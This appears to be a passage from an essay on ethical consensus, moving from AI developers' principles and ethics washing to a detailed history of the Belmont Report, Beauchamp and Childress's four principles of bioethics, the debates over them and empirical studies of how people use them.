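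Rawls was writing about citizens and constitutions, so his test applies to companies only by analogy. It still helps interpret the competitor clauses in some developers' commitments, which make those commitments depend on what rival developers do. A company that will pause only if its rivals pause might, like the sixteenth-century churches, accept the rule only until it becomes dominant. Or it might sincerely want the rule to bind everyone and believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Both kinds of company would behave alike in a close race, but only the sincere one would keep the rule if it were far ahead of its rivals.

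Rawls added that people who agree on principles of justice also need to agree on how to assess evidence. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an institution satisfies the principles, and their agreement is, he wrote, "worthless". Two developers could likewise adopt the same capability threshold and still disagree about which tests would show that a model had crossed it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described agreements that settle even less. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, while leaving the fundamental principle open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considered this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show one another respect.

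People can also agree on an abstract principle without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreement on particular doctrines and practices from agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. People need abstract agreement to write a constitution, but they must then agree on particulars to live under it. AI principles documents mostly contain abstract agreement. By contrast, members of the US commission that wrote the Belmont Report agreed more readily about cases than about theory.

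Parties can have a real consensus about what must be done without sharing reasons, but they must share more than words. Rawls's overlapping consensus would count, because the parties accept the same principles, agree how to apply them, and would keep to them after a shift in power. Agreement on particular cases also counts, but only for cases much like the ones the parties have decided. The committees that rejected a drug trial for different reasons cannot assume they will agree on the next one. A *modus vivendi* is a real agreement about rules, though it may end without much warning. Agreement on an abstraction does not count unless the parties also agree on rules or cases that fall under it.

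It makes sense to apply this standard topic by topic, since hardly any field of ethics would meet it across the board. Parties might have a real consensus on obtaining consent and none on paying participants. An abstract agreement that fails the standard can still be useful. A constitution might never be finished if its drafters had to settle every future case first, and the words they choose can help later generations reach a consensus that the drafters did not have themselves.

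### Signing a principle for strategic reasons

An organisation may sign a principle it doesn't intend to act on. If signing requires nothing of an organisation, both sincere and insincere ones will sign, so a signature doesn't distinguish them. Signing may even benefit an organisation if it persuades a government that no law is needed. Critics call this ethics washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) describes how people used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, until many came to identify it with a shallow appearance of good behaviour.

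The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave one of the best-known inside accounts of ethics washing. He belonged to the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group, whose list of requirements Fung and Etienne later compared with China's. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and a colleague, Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando, initially had the task of defining red lines, things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and drew up several. By March 2019, Metzinger (2019) was reporting in slides that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry strongly dominated the guidelines. In an op-ed that April, he charged that industry was cultivating ethical debates "to buy time". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some draft text, quoted the line with approval.

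A red line is a rule, so on this account the group reached agreement on the words by giving up some possible rules. Large committees often reach agreement this way, and the text would be the same whether the members opposed to red lines wanted to escape regulation or honestly thought the lines were in the wrong place. Metzinger witnessed the negotiations but could not know everyone's motives. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, according to an extract of the op-ed published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If any members hoped to prevent a law, they failed, because the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and prohibited some uses of AI outright.

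Counting words is a poor way to detect ethics washing. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and the article that used such words most did so to give a new executive's former job title at Uber. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues may be right that this shows a narrowing of how the company discusses AI in public. But OpenAI could keep or break its rule about safeguards for models at the High cybersecurity threshold without using the word "ethics".

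A company may sincerely endorse a principle and still fail to act on it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports. It proposes the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company keeps its ethical oversight in place but the reviewers lose influence over decisions as competition grows. They may have less time for each review, for example, or no power to stop a release. An outside study of four companies cannot establish how often this happens or whether competition is the cause. The idea is still a useful warning against looking only at sincerity, because under pressure a company that means what it signs may behave much like one that does not.

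Defenders of principles reply that even an insincere public endorsement is useful, because others can hold the signatory to it. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), a proposal for financial technology firms, warns against using ethical codes to delay legislation, but also suggests that a clear guide, once many companies accept it, would make malpractice easy to detect. Principles can also lead to binding rules, and might even supply some of the wording of a law that a signatory hoped to avoid. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) acknowledges the complaint that AI principles are "toothless", but adds that they were already shaping regulation in Europe and the United States and the design of companies' impact assessments.

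Critics can hold a signatory to a specific promise more easily than to a general value. When Anthropic dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Zvi Mowshowitz could point to the old text. The criticism did not restore the promise, so this kind of accountability may damage a company's reputation somewhat without changing what it does. If a company has endorsed only a general value such as fairness, it can answer a charge of unfairness by saying that it has a different conception of fairness. Its critics then have no clear reply unless they and the company already agree about some of the cases.

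## How bioethics came to share its principles

Research ethics in the United States got its principles from a commission that Congress created after a scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed the course of untreated syphilis in hundreds of poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It misled the men about the study and withheld penicillin from them long after it had become the standard treatment. The study ended within months of a journalist exposing it.

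In July 1974, Congress responded with the National Research Act, which set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its eleven members included scientists, lawyers and theologians. They had to recommend how to protect people in research, especially those least able to protect themselves, such as children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. They also had to identify the basic ethical principles behind research on people.

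Everyone agreed that the Tuskegee study was wrong, but this gave the Commission limited help because most of the questions before it were harder. In a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Oral History of the Belmont Report*, Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted most of the report, described Tuskegee as a "big red flag" that did little to settle what researchers could do with children or prisoners.

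### Three principles for three practices

In February 1976, the commissioners spent four days at Belmont House in Maryland. They discussed as many as seven principles and settled on three. The Belmont Report paired each with a practice.

| Principle | General requirement | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot | Informed consent |
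| Beneficence | Do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms | Assessment of risks and benefits |
| Justice | Distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Selection of subjects |

The Act had already told the commissioners to consider informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects, so they did not derive these practices from their three principles. Consent was also the first requirement of the Nuremberg Code, which dates from the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War.

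The commissioners also wanted principles because they found the existing codes inadequate. The Belmont Report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*) states that the rules in such codes sometimes conflict, are often hard to interpret, and may not cover complex situations. Broader principles would give people a basis for writing, criticising and interpreting rules. The commissioners admitted that principles would not settle every dispute. For example, respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from prison pressures that might make them volunteer.

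The Belmont Report left the meaning of justice especially open. It listed five accepted ways of distributing burdens and benefits (equally, or according to need, effort, contribution to society or merit) and did not choose among them. In Rawls's terms, it adopted a concept of justice without a particular conception of it. But it condemned some specific practices, such as choosing research subjects because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

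Beauchamp joined the staff after the retreat and asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, what the three principles meant. As Beauchamp told HHS, Yesley replied that he wasn't sure, that he wasn't sure the Commission was either, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out. Beauchamp remembered complete agreement on the three terms, but not on what they meant or how they were related. He argued that "respect for persons" conflated respecting people's choices with protecting people who cannot choose. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, did not want to reopen the subject, and he preserved the agreement on wording partly by limiting discussion of what the words meant.

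The commissioners also declined to rank the principles. Beauchamp thought that in practice informed consent came first, because research could not go ahead without it, and that justice came a distant third.

### Agreement on cases and disagreement on reasons

The Commission agreed on much more than three terms. By Beauchamp's count, it produced 17 volumes and more than 100 recommendations, many of which became federal regulations. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner, called the principles "just a small piece of the overall work" in an interview for HHS's *Oral History of the Belmont Report*. Congress had required a report on human fetal research within months of the first meeting, so the commissioners were making decisions about a bitterly contested subject well before they went to Belmont House.

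The best-known account of how they reached their decisions comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to the Commission. Toulmin drew on the experience in a 1981 essay, "The Tyranny of Principles", and in a lecture the next year. Toulmin (1982) recalled in *Equity and Principles* that many onlookers had expected the meetings to break down into a confusion of rival opinions, and that one had joked that the Commission would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five.

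Instead, the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. Suppose, to invent an example, that researchers wanted to draw spinal fluid from healthy five-year-olds. The commissioners could ask whether this was more like weighing a child, which everyone would allow, or performing unnecessary surgery, which everyone would forbid, and in what respects.

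The commissioners began to disagree when they explained which principles justified their shared conclusions. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He concluded that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He came to suspect that members used principles mainly to connect the group's conclusion with the rest of their own beliefs.

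Jonsen and Toulmin built on this experience in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts with clear cases and judges doubtful ones by comparing them with the clear ones. It had had a bad reputation since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits for using it to excuse almost anything. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a 1998 talk to a later national commission, Jonsen said that the commissioners believed in principles but "worked as casuists".

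Even so, Jonsen considered Belmont's three principles both necessary and sufficient for the ethics of research on people, and he wanted them to stay firm. He worried that a document inviting researchers to balance principles would encourage unscrupulous researchers to find convenient exceptions.

#### Beauchamp's recollections

Beauchamp remembered more conflict than Toulmin did. In *Children and Clinical Research*, a talk to the President's Council on Bioethics, Beauchamp (2006) said the Commission's deliberations repeatedly stalled over about a year. The commissioners could not agree on how much risk researchers may impose on children who will not benefit from a study. A strict limit would rule out much valuable research on childhood disease, but a looser one would let researchers use children for other people's benefit without the children's consent.

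The Commission eventually accepted slightly more than minimal risk under certain conditions. Two of its eleven members, Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle, dissented. They objected that the recommendation had only a utilitarian justification, because it defended the risk to some children by the benefit to others. Jonsen told HHS that the Commission almost reached a dead end over riskier studies in an emergency such as polio. It could not say in advance whether such a study would be acceptable, and left the question until somebody proposed one.

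Toulmin's account fits the dispute over children poorly, because the commissioners disagreed about the verdict and the dissenters objected on grounds of principle. But he had claimed only near-agreement, which is compatible with two dissents on the hardest question. Later recollections also give him some support. Beauchamp and Jonsen had both helped to write the Belmont Report, yet they disagreed about which principle lay behind the decisions on children. Beauchamp accepted the dissenters' view that the majority had relied heavily on public benefit, though he thought it had other commitments too. Jonsen maintained that the exceptions the Commission allowed were based on respect for persons. The two men were, however, discussing somewhat different recommendations.

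These accounts are participants' memories, some of them decades old. Beauchamp remembered settling the final wording with Jonsen and Toulmin in a government meeting room, while Jonsen remembered a larger group making the final cuts at his home in San Francisco. There may have been two sessions. Toulmin was also arguing against excessive reliance on principles, so he had a reason to emphasise how little the principles had contributed.

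A more serious limitation is that the commissioners reached their verdicts together, at monthly meetings over nearly four years. Their agreement is good evidence that people with different beliefs can reach shared decisions about cases through discussion, but much weaker evidence that they would have made the same decisions separately.

A chapter published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, treats the agreement Toulmin saw among the commissioners as a kind of overlapping consensus. Rawls's phrase fits imperfectly, because the commissioners shared recommendations and three loosely defined terms but no conception of justice. Sunstein's idea of agreement on particulars seems to fit better.

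The Belmont principles were therefore partly a summary of verdicts the commissioners had already reached. Beauchamp wrote the report with the arguments over children constantly in mind, and he kept checking his drafts for consistency with the other volumes. The summary was only partial because the commissioners chose the three terms before they had finished their reports on prisoners and children. A commissioner who read "beneficence" in the final text could connect it with years of argument about particular kinds of study, and so would know far more about what it required than a reader who had only the word.

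### From three principles to four

While he was drafting the Belmont Report, Beauchamp was also writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics. They planned for the principles to help resolve cases and for the cases to test the principles, according to their original book proposal, which they quoted in an article of the same name in Bioethics Today marking the book's fortieth anniversary. This was closer to Toulmin's view than the word "principlism" suggests, because a clear judgment about a case could count against a principle.

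The book made three main changes. First, it separated non-maleficence from beneficence. The commissioners had put "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits" under one heading, although the two can conflict, as when an experiment would injure one person and help thousands. Separating them makes it easier to see that somebody has to choose between them.

Second, the book replaced respect for persons with respect for autonomy, a change similar to the one Beauchamp had failed to persuade the Commission to make. Respect for autonomy concerns the choices of people who can make them, so the case for protecting an infant or an unconscious patient has to come mainly from the other principles.

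Third, the book applied the principles to medicine as a whole, which changed what some of the words meant. In Belmont, beneficence includes the benefit of research to the public, while in ordinary patient care it means almost entirely the patient's welfare. Belmont discusses justice mainly in terms of who becomes a research subject, but in medicine as a whole justice also concerns who receives treatment and who pays for it. Even people within bioethics could use the same terms for different things without noticing. Beauchamp complained in his 2006 talk that the President's Council had explained the principles entirely in terms of patients and public health, without mentioning research.

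Participants disagree about who borrowed from whom. Jonsen told HHS that Beauchamp and Childress took Belmont's framework and turned its three principles into four by dividing beneficence. Beauchamp told HHS this was a myth. Childress had been working on their book for about a year when Beauchamp joined the Commission's staff, and Beauchamp said the two texts "grew up together" after that. Beauchamp carried ideas back and forth between the Commission and Childress. The Commission had also paid Childress to write one of five essays on the idea of an ethical principle.

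Beauchamp was better placed to know how the book developed, and Jonsen acknowledged that both authors had contributed to the Commission's thinking. On either account, both lists came from one small group, so they are not independent discoveries of the same principles.

### How the principles spread

Neither Beauchamp nor Jonsen expected the Belmont Report to matter much. Beauchamp thought he had received the assignment because he was new and nobody else wanted it. Jonsen saw the report as a short preface to the regulations.

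Toulmin's lecture suggests a possible explanation for the principles' success, although he was discussing ancient Rome. In the city's early centuries, a small college of priests could settle disputes without citing general rules, because their neighbours trusted their judgment. Drawing on the legal historian Peter Stein, Toulmin described how Romans came to rely on stated rules as the city grew. They had to keep junior judges consistent, teach law students, deal with foreign peoples and run a bureaucracy. American research ethics went through something similar. Eleven commissioners could argue about cases for years, but hospitals and universities across the country needed something they could teach new members of their research ethics committees.

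The book spread the vocabulary to medical and nursing schools and had reached its eighth edition by 2019. In Britain, the doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon promoted the four principles to physicians in the *British Medical Journal*. The principles also entered national rules. Under the US government's 2017 revision of the Common Rule, an agency head who waives part of the rule must normally use procedures consistent with the Belmont principles.

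The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, adopted the Belmont Report's three principles. Its 1993 and 2002 guidelines for research on people both begin from respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Declaration of Helsinki, which is older than the Belmont Report, developed separately and had its own disputes.

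More people probably picked up the words than understood them. Jonsen once addressed a group of committee members in Portland and found that many knew the federal regulations but had never heard of the Belmont Report. He also regretted that readers thought the report had settled matters. The Commission had wanted a permanent ethics board to interpret the principles as new problems arose, somewhat as a supreme court interprets a constitution, but no such board was operating when Jonsen spoke in 1998.

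With no interpreter, people could easily adopt the terms without the case discussions. *AI4People* later did this when it brought the four principles of bioethics into AI ethics. It could hardly have brought in the Commission's decisions about prisoners and sick children too, since those decisions concerned quite different problems.

### The European list

Other scholars offered alternatives to the four principles. In 2000, the Danish philosophers Jacob Rendtorff and Peter Kemp proposed autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability as basic principles for European bioethics and law. They argued that Beauchamp and Childress had too thin an idea of the human person and gave autonomy too large a role. Some people cannot make their own decisions, so respect for autonomy alone cannot protect them.

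Bladt, Vorup-Jensen and Ebbesen (2023) describe this debate from the perspective of the four principles in *Principles for Just Prioritization of Expensive Biological Therapies*. They report Beauchamp's reply that a principle should state an obligation, and that it is unclear what dignity or vulnerability obliges anyone to do. Beauchamp also replies that the European values, if properly formulated, apply everywhere and so are not especially European.

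The first reply is fair, but supporters of the European list could answer it by adding a few words, such as "do not exploit people who are vulnerable". Beauchamp and Childress also never relied on autonomy alone, since they had three other principles. On many questions the two lists lead to the same rule. Under either, a researcher may not experiment on an unconscious patient merely because the patient is available. The lists are more likely to diverge when a competent adult wants to do something that others find degrading, such as selling a kidney. Dignity and integrity count directly against the sale, while respect for autonomy counts in favour of it. Someone using the four principles might still oppose the sale because of the harm or because most sellers would be poor.

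Danes have used the American list too. The Danish Council on Ethics cited Beauchamp and Childress in a 2018 report on setting priorities in health care. Beauchamp and Childress recommend that the state guarantee everyone a decent minimum of care and that people pay for anything beyond it. Bladt and colleagues interviewed Danes with experience of costly antibody drugs or of setting priorities for expensive medicines, and concluded that in Denmark the guarantee should also cover expensive medicines and other scarce treatments. They call the principle of justice useful once "slightly modified", but the modification determines whether a patient with multiple sclerosis has to pay for a very expensive drug.

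Governments adopted UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005 without having to choose between the lists. The declaration's fifteen articles of principle cover autonomy, benefit and harm, and justice, as well as human dignity, vulnerability and personal integrity. They also cover solidarity, cultural diversity and the protection of future generations. Almost any government could find its own values among so many. Another article says that the principles are complementary and that each should be considered in the context of the others, but it does not say which should take priority when two conflict.

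## How a principle becomes a rule

Beauchamp and Childress gave more guidance than UNESCO on conflicts between principles. Their method is to identify the principles that apply to a case, narrow them until they are specific enough to act on, weigh any that still conflict, and check the result against other moral judgments.

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God forbids them to accept blood, which has made them a standard example in bioethics. Suppose an adult Witness refuses a transfusion although she understands that she will probably die without one. Suppose also that two parents of the same faith refuse a transfusion for their four-year-old son, who will probably die without it. In the United States and Britain, doctors would normally accept the woman's refusal and ask a court for permission to treat the boy. The method can justify both decisions, but people who follow it carefully could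 also reach different ones.

### Finding the principles that apply

The four principles bind people unless something outweighs them. Beauchamp and Childress took this idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that a duty such as keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act, and decides the matter if no other duty conflicts. *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) placed the principles between rules of thumb and absolute requirements.

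A duty still matters when another duty outweighs it. The surgeon who accepts the woman's refusal still has a duty to help her, for example with drugs and techniques that reduce bleeding. Duties that can be outweighed are usually called *prima facie*, "at first sight", but Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, notes that this term wrongly suggests the duty may turn out to have been an illusion. Some philosophers prefer *pro tanto*, "as far as that goes".

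In the woman's case, respect for autonomy favours accepting her refusal and beneficence favours the transfusion. Beneficence also favours treating the boy, but it is less clear how autonomy applies to him. A four-year-old cannot make this choice, and his parents' authority over him differs from a person's authority over her own body. Some people would treat the parents' claim as a matter of respect for autonomy, and others would say that the principle protects only the patient. They could disagree about this before weighing the principles against each other.

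### Specification

The principles are too general for a surgeon to act on, so somebody has to specify them. The philosopher Henry Richardson named and defined specification in a 1990 article. In Furlan's account of the definition, a narrow norm specifies a broad one if it meets three conditions. Everything that satisfies the narrow norm must also satisfy the broad one. The narrow norm must add details, such as who must act, when, how or towards whom. Those details must be relevant to the broad norm. For example, "respect patients' autonomy" can be specified as "when patients have lost the ability to decide, doctors should follow the instructions they wrote beforehand".

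The woman's surgeon might adopt these two rules:

- Respect a competent adult's refusal of any treatment, if she understands what will happen without it.
- Give life-saving treatment to people who accept it, and to people who cannot decide and have not refused it in advance.

The principles no longer conflict, because the rule about life-saving treatment does not cover this patient. Richardson thought that once people had specified their norms well enough for a situation, it would often be obvious what to do.

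But the surgeon removed the conflict by narrowing beneficence. A colleague could narrow autonomy instead:

- Respect a competent adult's refusal of any treatment that she does not need to stay alive.
- Give life-saving treatment to everyone who needs it.

Both pairs of rules seem to meet Richardson's conditions, and neither contains a conflict. Yet under one pair the woman dies, and under the other the surgeon transfuses her against her will. The definition can be used to check whether a rule specifies a principle, but not to choose between specifications.

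The colleague's rules would shock most doctors now, but doctors long held similar views. Beauchamp quotes Thomas Percival, the English physician whose 1803 book was the model for the American Medical Association's first code of ethics. Percival held that if the truth might kill a patient who asked for it, the patient's right to it was "suspended, and even annihilated".

Beauchamp's example shows how one principle can lead to incompatible rules. A doctor who also does research owes present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge. One rule would forbid such doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. Another would allow it if they told the patients about their two roles and any conflict of interest. Beauchamp suggested the second rule for cases where everyone would benefit from combining the roles.

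### Balancing

Specification cannot settle every conflict in advance. When two principles still conflict, somebody has to decide which should prevail in that case. Beauchamp and Childress call this balancing. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) repeats their example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. The doctor considers how urgent the trip is, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take over.

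Critics complained that this was just intuition. Richardson objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of balancing by intuition. Beauchamp and Childress responded by relying more on specification and by setting conditions for overriding a principle. Recent editions of their book list six conditions. The table applies them to the boy's case, on the assumption that his parents' wishes have some moral weight.

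| Condition for overriding a principle | The boy's transfusion |
|---|---|
| There are better reasons to act on the principle that prevails | He will probably die, and he has not chosen his parents' faith |
| The act has a realistic chance of achieving its aim | Blood is likely to save him |
| No morally preferable alternative is available | Surgeons cannot control the bleeding without blood |
| The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim | The court overrules the parents about this treatment only |
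| Those responsible minimise the bad effects | Staff explain the decision and let the parents stay with him |
| They treat everyone affected impartially | They would do the same to parents of any religion or none |

The case for transfusing him is strong. According to Braus, Beauchamp held that principlism requires a doctor to override a Witness parent in this situation.

Now suppose that the boy needs a planned operation. He has a 1% chance of dying if the surgeons may use blood and a 4% chance if they may not (these figures are invented). One doctor thinks that three more deaths in every hundred operations are reason enough to overrule the parents. Another points out that parents may expose their children to some risks for the sake of a way of life, and regards surgery without blood as the morally preferable alternative. Both doctors have considered all six conditions, but they disagree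 about how much extra risk justifies overruling a parent, which the conditions do not specify.

They could also disagree about what counts as harm. The parents may believe the transfusion would damage their son's relationship with God, and he may come to believe it himself. A doctor who gives this no weight will find the case easier to decide than one who gives it a little.

### Checking for coherence

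Beauchamp and Childress test a specified norm by how well it fits with the rest of people's moral beliefs. They took this method, called reflective equilibrium, from Rawls. People start with the moral judgments they are most confident of and least likely to be biased about, such as that racial discrimination is wrong. They then look for principles that account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure.

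This test counts against the colleague who would transfuse the woman by force. Almost everyone accepts that a competent patient with cancer may refuse another round of chemotherapy, even if it would prolong their life. The colleague's rules would require doctors to impose the treatment.

However, the colleague could restore coherence by limiting forced treatment to cases in which it would return the patient to health. This would rule out chemotherapy that might give a dying patient a few miserable months, but allow a transfusion that could give the woman forty good years. Most people would still reject the new rule, perhaps because they think a competent adult may also refuse an amputation that would save her. If the colleague is willing to give up that judgment, the two of them will have different but coherent sets of beliefs.

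Coherence is also a vague standard. Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007), in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, used a version of the method and acknowledged that terms such as "match" and "fit" are not well defined. Checking for coherence can expose a rule that people adopted carelessly or for convenience, but careful people may still end up with different rules.

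### Clouser and Gert's critique

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, the critics who coined the word "principlism", published the best-known attack on this approach in 1990. They developed it over the next sixteen years, partly with Charles Culver. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, reconstructs the debate. The central argument runs roughly as follows:

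1. A genuine moral principle summarises a theory. Mill's principle of utility summarises utilitarianism, for example, so someone unsure what it requires can go back to the theory.
2. The four principles do not summarise a theory. They are headings for separate concerns, each prominent in a different theory: autonomy in Kant's, beneficence in Mill's, justice in Rawls's and non-maleficence in Gert's own.
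3. These theories are incompatible, and Beauchamp and Childress offer no further theory that ties the principles together.
4. The principles therefore cannot generate specific rules, because there is nothing behind the headings from which to derive them.
5. Nor can they settle conflicts, because there is nothing above them to determine which should prevail.

If this is right, people who appeal to the principles must get their answers from somewhere else. They may believe the principles led them to a decision when they relied on their own opinions. Justice was the critics' clearest example. The principle is that distribution should be fair, but it includes no particular account of fairness, so a doctor deciding who gets the last intensive care bed learns only that fairness matters.

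Clouser and Gert also objected that the principles mix what morality requires with what it merely encourages. Everyone can always obey a rule against deceiving patients, but nobody can help everyone who needs help. Beauchamp and Childress replied that morality does require some help, and that even Gert accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in your arms. Annoni thinks they made too much of this, since it was the only such exception Gert allowed. But doctors and nurses take on duties to help their own patients, as Gert and his colleagues recognised, so the objection has less force within medicine than outside it.

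#### The replies

Beauchamp and Childress conceded much of the second and third premises. They said they had never claimed to have a general moral theory, and that it is unreasonable to expect much more than a classification scheme from the principles until somebody specifies them. But they rejected the conclusion that the principles cannot lead to specific rules. In their view, people develop the rules by specifying the principles in light of cases, laws, professional traditions and other moral beliefs, and do not need to derive them from a theory. The philosopher David DeGrazia, who applied Richardson's idea to medical ethics in 1992, argued that this "specified principlism" did not need a systematic relationship between the principles, because people could judge the result by its coherence.

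Defenders also reply that no rival theory settles every conflict. Gert's procedure, for example, has two steps. People first describe the case using only features anyone could understand. They then ask what would happen if everybody knew that people were free to act this way in such cases. If all impartial, rational people would favour allowing the act, it is strongly justified. If none would, it is unjustified, and if they are divided, it is controversial.

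This would probably justify the transfusion in the boy's emergency, since few people would want doctors to let small children die whenever their parents object. For the planned operation, impartial people might well disagree about the extra 3% risk. Gert and his co-authors accept such disagreement, arguing that equally informed, impartial and rational people can rank harms differently, estimate the facts differently or interpret moral rules differently. They even call a moral theory false if it claims that every disagreement can be resolved.

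Another way to settle conflicts is to rank the principles in advance. Furlan lists several proposals. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, for instance, put autonomy above beneficence, and Robert Veatch ranked principles that do not depend on an act's consequences above those that do. Braus would turn beneficence into a principle of reducing unnecessary suffering and use it to decide between the others. A ranking settles conflicts among people who accept it, but the variety of proposals suggests that choosing one is as contentious as many of the conflicts it would settle.

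#### What survives of the critique

People have used the principles to write rules that doctors can follow, so the charge that the principles cannot lead to specific rules is wrong. Even without rules, a list of principles can help someone who would otherwise overlook a consideration. Harris, in *In praise of unprincipled ethics*, calls the four principles a useful checklist for newcomers and perhaps for inexperienced ethics committees, but warns that bioethics as a whole would become sterile if everyone worked this way.

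The critics' more lasting point is that the method has no independent standard for choosing between specifications. Annoni argues that Beauchamp and Childress ask people to specify principles impartially without explaining what impartiality means. This matters most when people specify principles that will govern themselves. Annoni's example is the World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, which was drafted and approved mainly by doctors, although it governs how they treat everyone else.

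Annoni may expect too much. Gert's more detailed account of impartiality still leaves some conflicts unresolved, and a defender of principlism can accept that some moral questions have more than one reasonable answer. But accepting this makes it harder to infer shared rules from shared principles. Two hospitals can endorse all four principles, specify them honestly, check them for coherence and still adopt conflicting rules, even though neither has made a mistake the other could point out.

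### Does everyone share the four principles?

Beauchamp and Childress also claim that their principles come from the "common morality", the norms that all morally serious people share. They first made this claim in the fourth edition of their book, in 1994. Annoni reads this as an attempt to take over a key part of Gert's theory. Gert and his co-authors found it ironic, since they had been using common morality to criticise principlism.

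The claim is hard to test fairly. If researchers found people who rejected respect for autonomy, a defender could say that those people were not serious about morality. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would need a way to identify morally serious people without asking whether they accept the principles. None of the following studies did this. But Beauchamp and Childress have invited empirical research on the question, and the studies' results help show how people use the principles.

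#### Ratings in medicine and business

Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, surveyed students, university staff and professionals in Switzerland. After excluding careless and incomplete responses, they had ratings from 317 people for 14 values that matter in medicine and from 247 people for 14 values that matter in business and finance. Participants used six-point scales to rate how moral each value was, how far it concerned the community rather than the self, and how far it concerned cooperation rather than competition. They also rated whether each value focused on acts or consequences, but the researchers left that scale out when they grouped the values.

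In medicine, respect, loyalty, responsibility and honesty consistently grouped together as the most moral values. None of the four principles was among them. Autonomy scored low on all three scales and came close to the least moral group, which consisted of cost-effectiveness, reputation and performance. In business, though, non-maleficence and fairness belonged to the most moral group. Christen and colleagues suggest that medical training may weaken the moral appeal of "do no harm", because surgeons have to cut people open to help them.

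They concluded that their results conflict with the common morality claim, but the conflict is weaker than it looks. They asked how moral each value was, and a person could accept a duty to respect patients' choices while thinking loyalty more moral. The scales also disadvantaged autonomy, because a value about individuals' own choices is likely to score low on concern for the community. Their examples of "respect" included honouring other people's privacy and accepting their differences, which many people would count as part of respecting autonomy. The study is better evidence that people attach different moral significance to the same word in different fields than it is against a common morality.

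#### Interviews in Denmark

Ebbesen and Pedersen interviewed four cancer doctors at a public hospital, four molecular biologists at a public university and four at a private drug company, for about an hour each. They found all four principles reflected in the interviewees' work and concluded that the principles apply in Danish biomedicine. But the interviewers had described the principles and asked whether they were at stake, which made finding them more likely. The study also cannot show what everyone accepts, because it covered only twelve people, all of whom grew up in Denmark.

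The interviews are more useful as evidence of how people specify the principles. When the biologists talked about avoiding harm, they mostly meant harm to the environment, their own health and laboratory animals, while the doctors meant harm to patients. Both groups thought nobody should pressure a patient into a decision. Only the doctors described a further duty to explain the options in language the patient could follow and to check that the patient had understood.

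One doctor sometimes did not invite eligible patients to join a trial, because they were in crisis and the doctor thought it unfair to make them decide. Ebbesen and Pedersen classed this as a case where respect for autonomy does not apply, because the patient is not competent to decide. Someone else could call it a failure to respect the autonomy of patients who were distressed but competent. We cannot tell from the interview alone which description is right.

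#### Rankings and decisions

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether the importance people give to each principle predicts what they decide. Page added truth-telling and confidentiality to the four principles and asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia which principle in each of the 15 possible pairs mattered more, and by how much. Page then converted each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, and the other averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.16.

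The students also read four medical scenarios, including one about a transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness's child, and rated how ethical the action in each was. None of the 24 correlations between the weights and these ratings was statistically significant. The largest was −0.17, so differences in that weight accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. For the transfusion, the correlations were −0.01 for autonomy and 0.06 for beneficence. The weights also did not predict what the students said they would do themselves.

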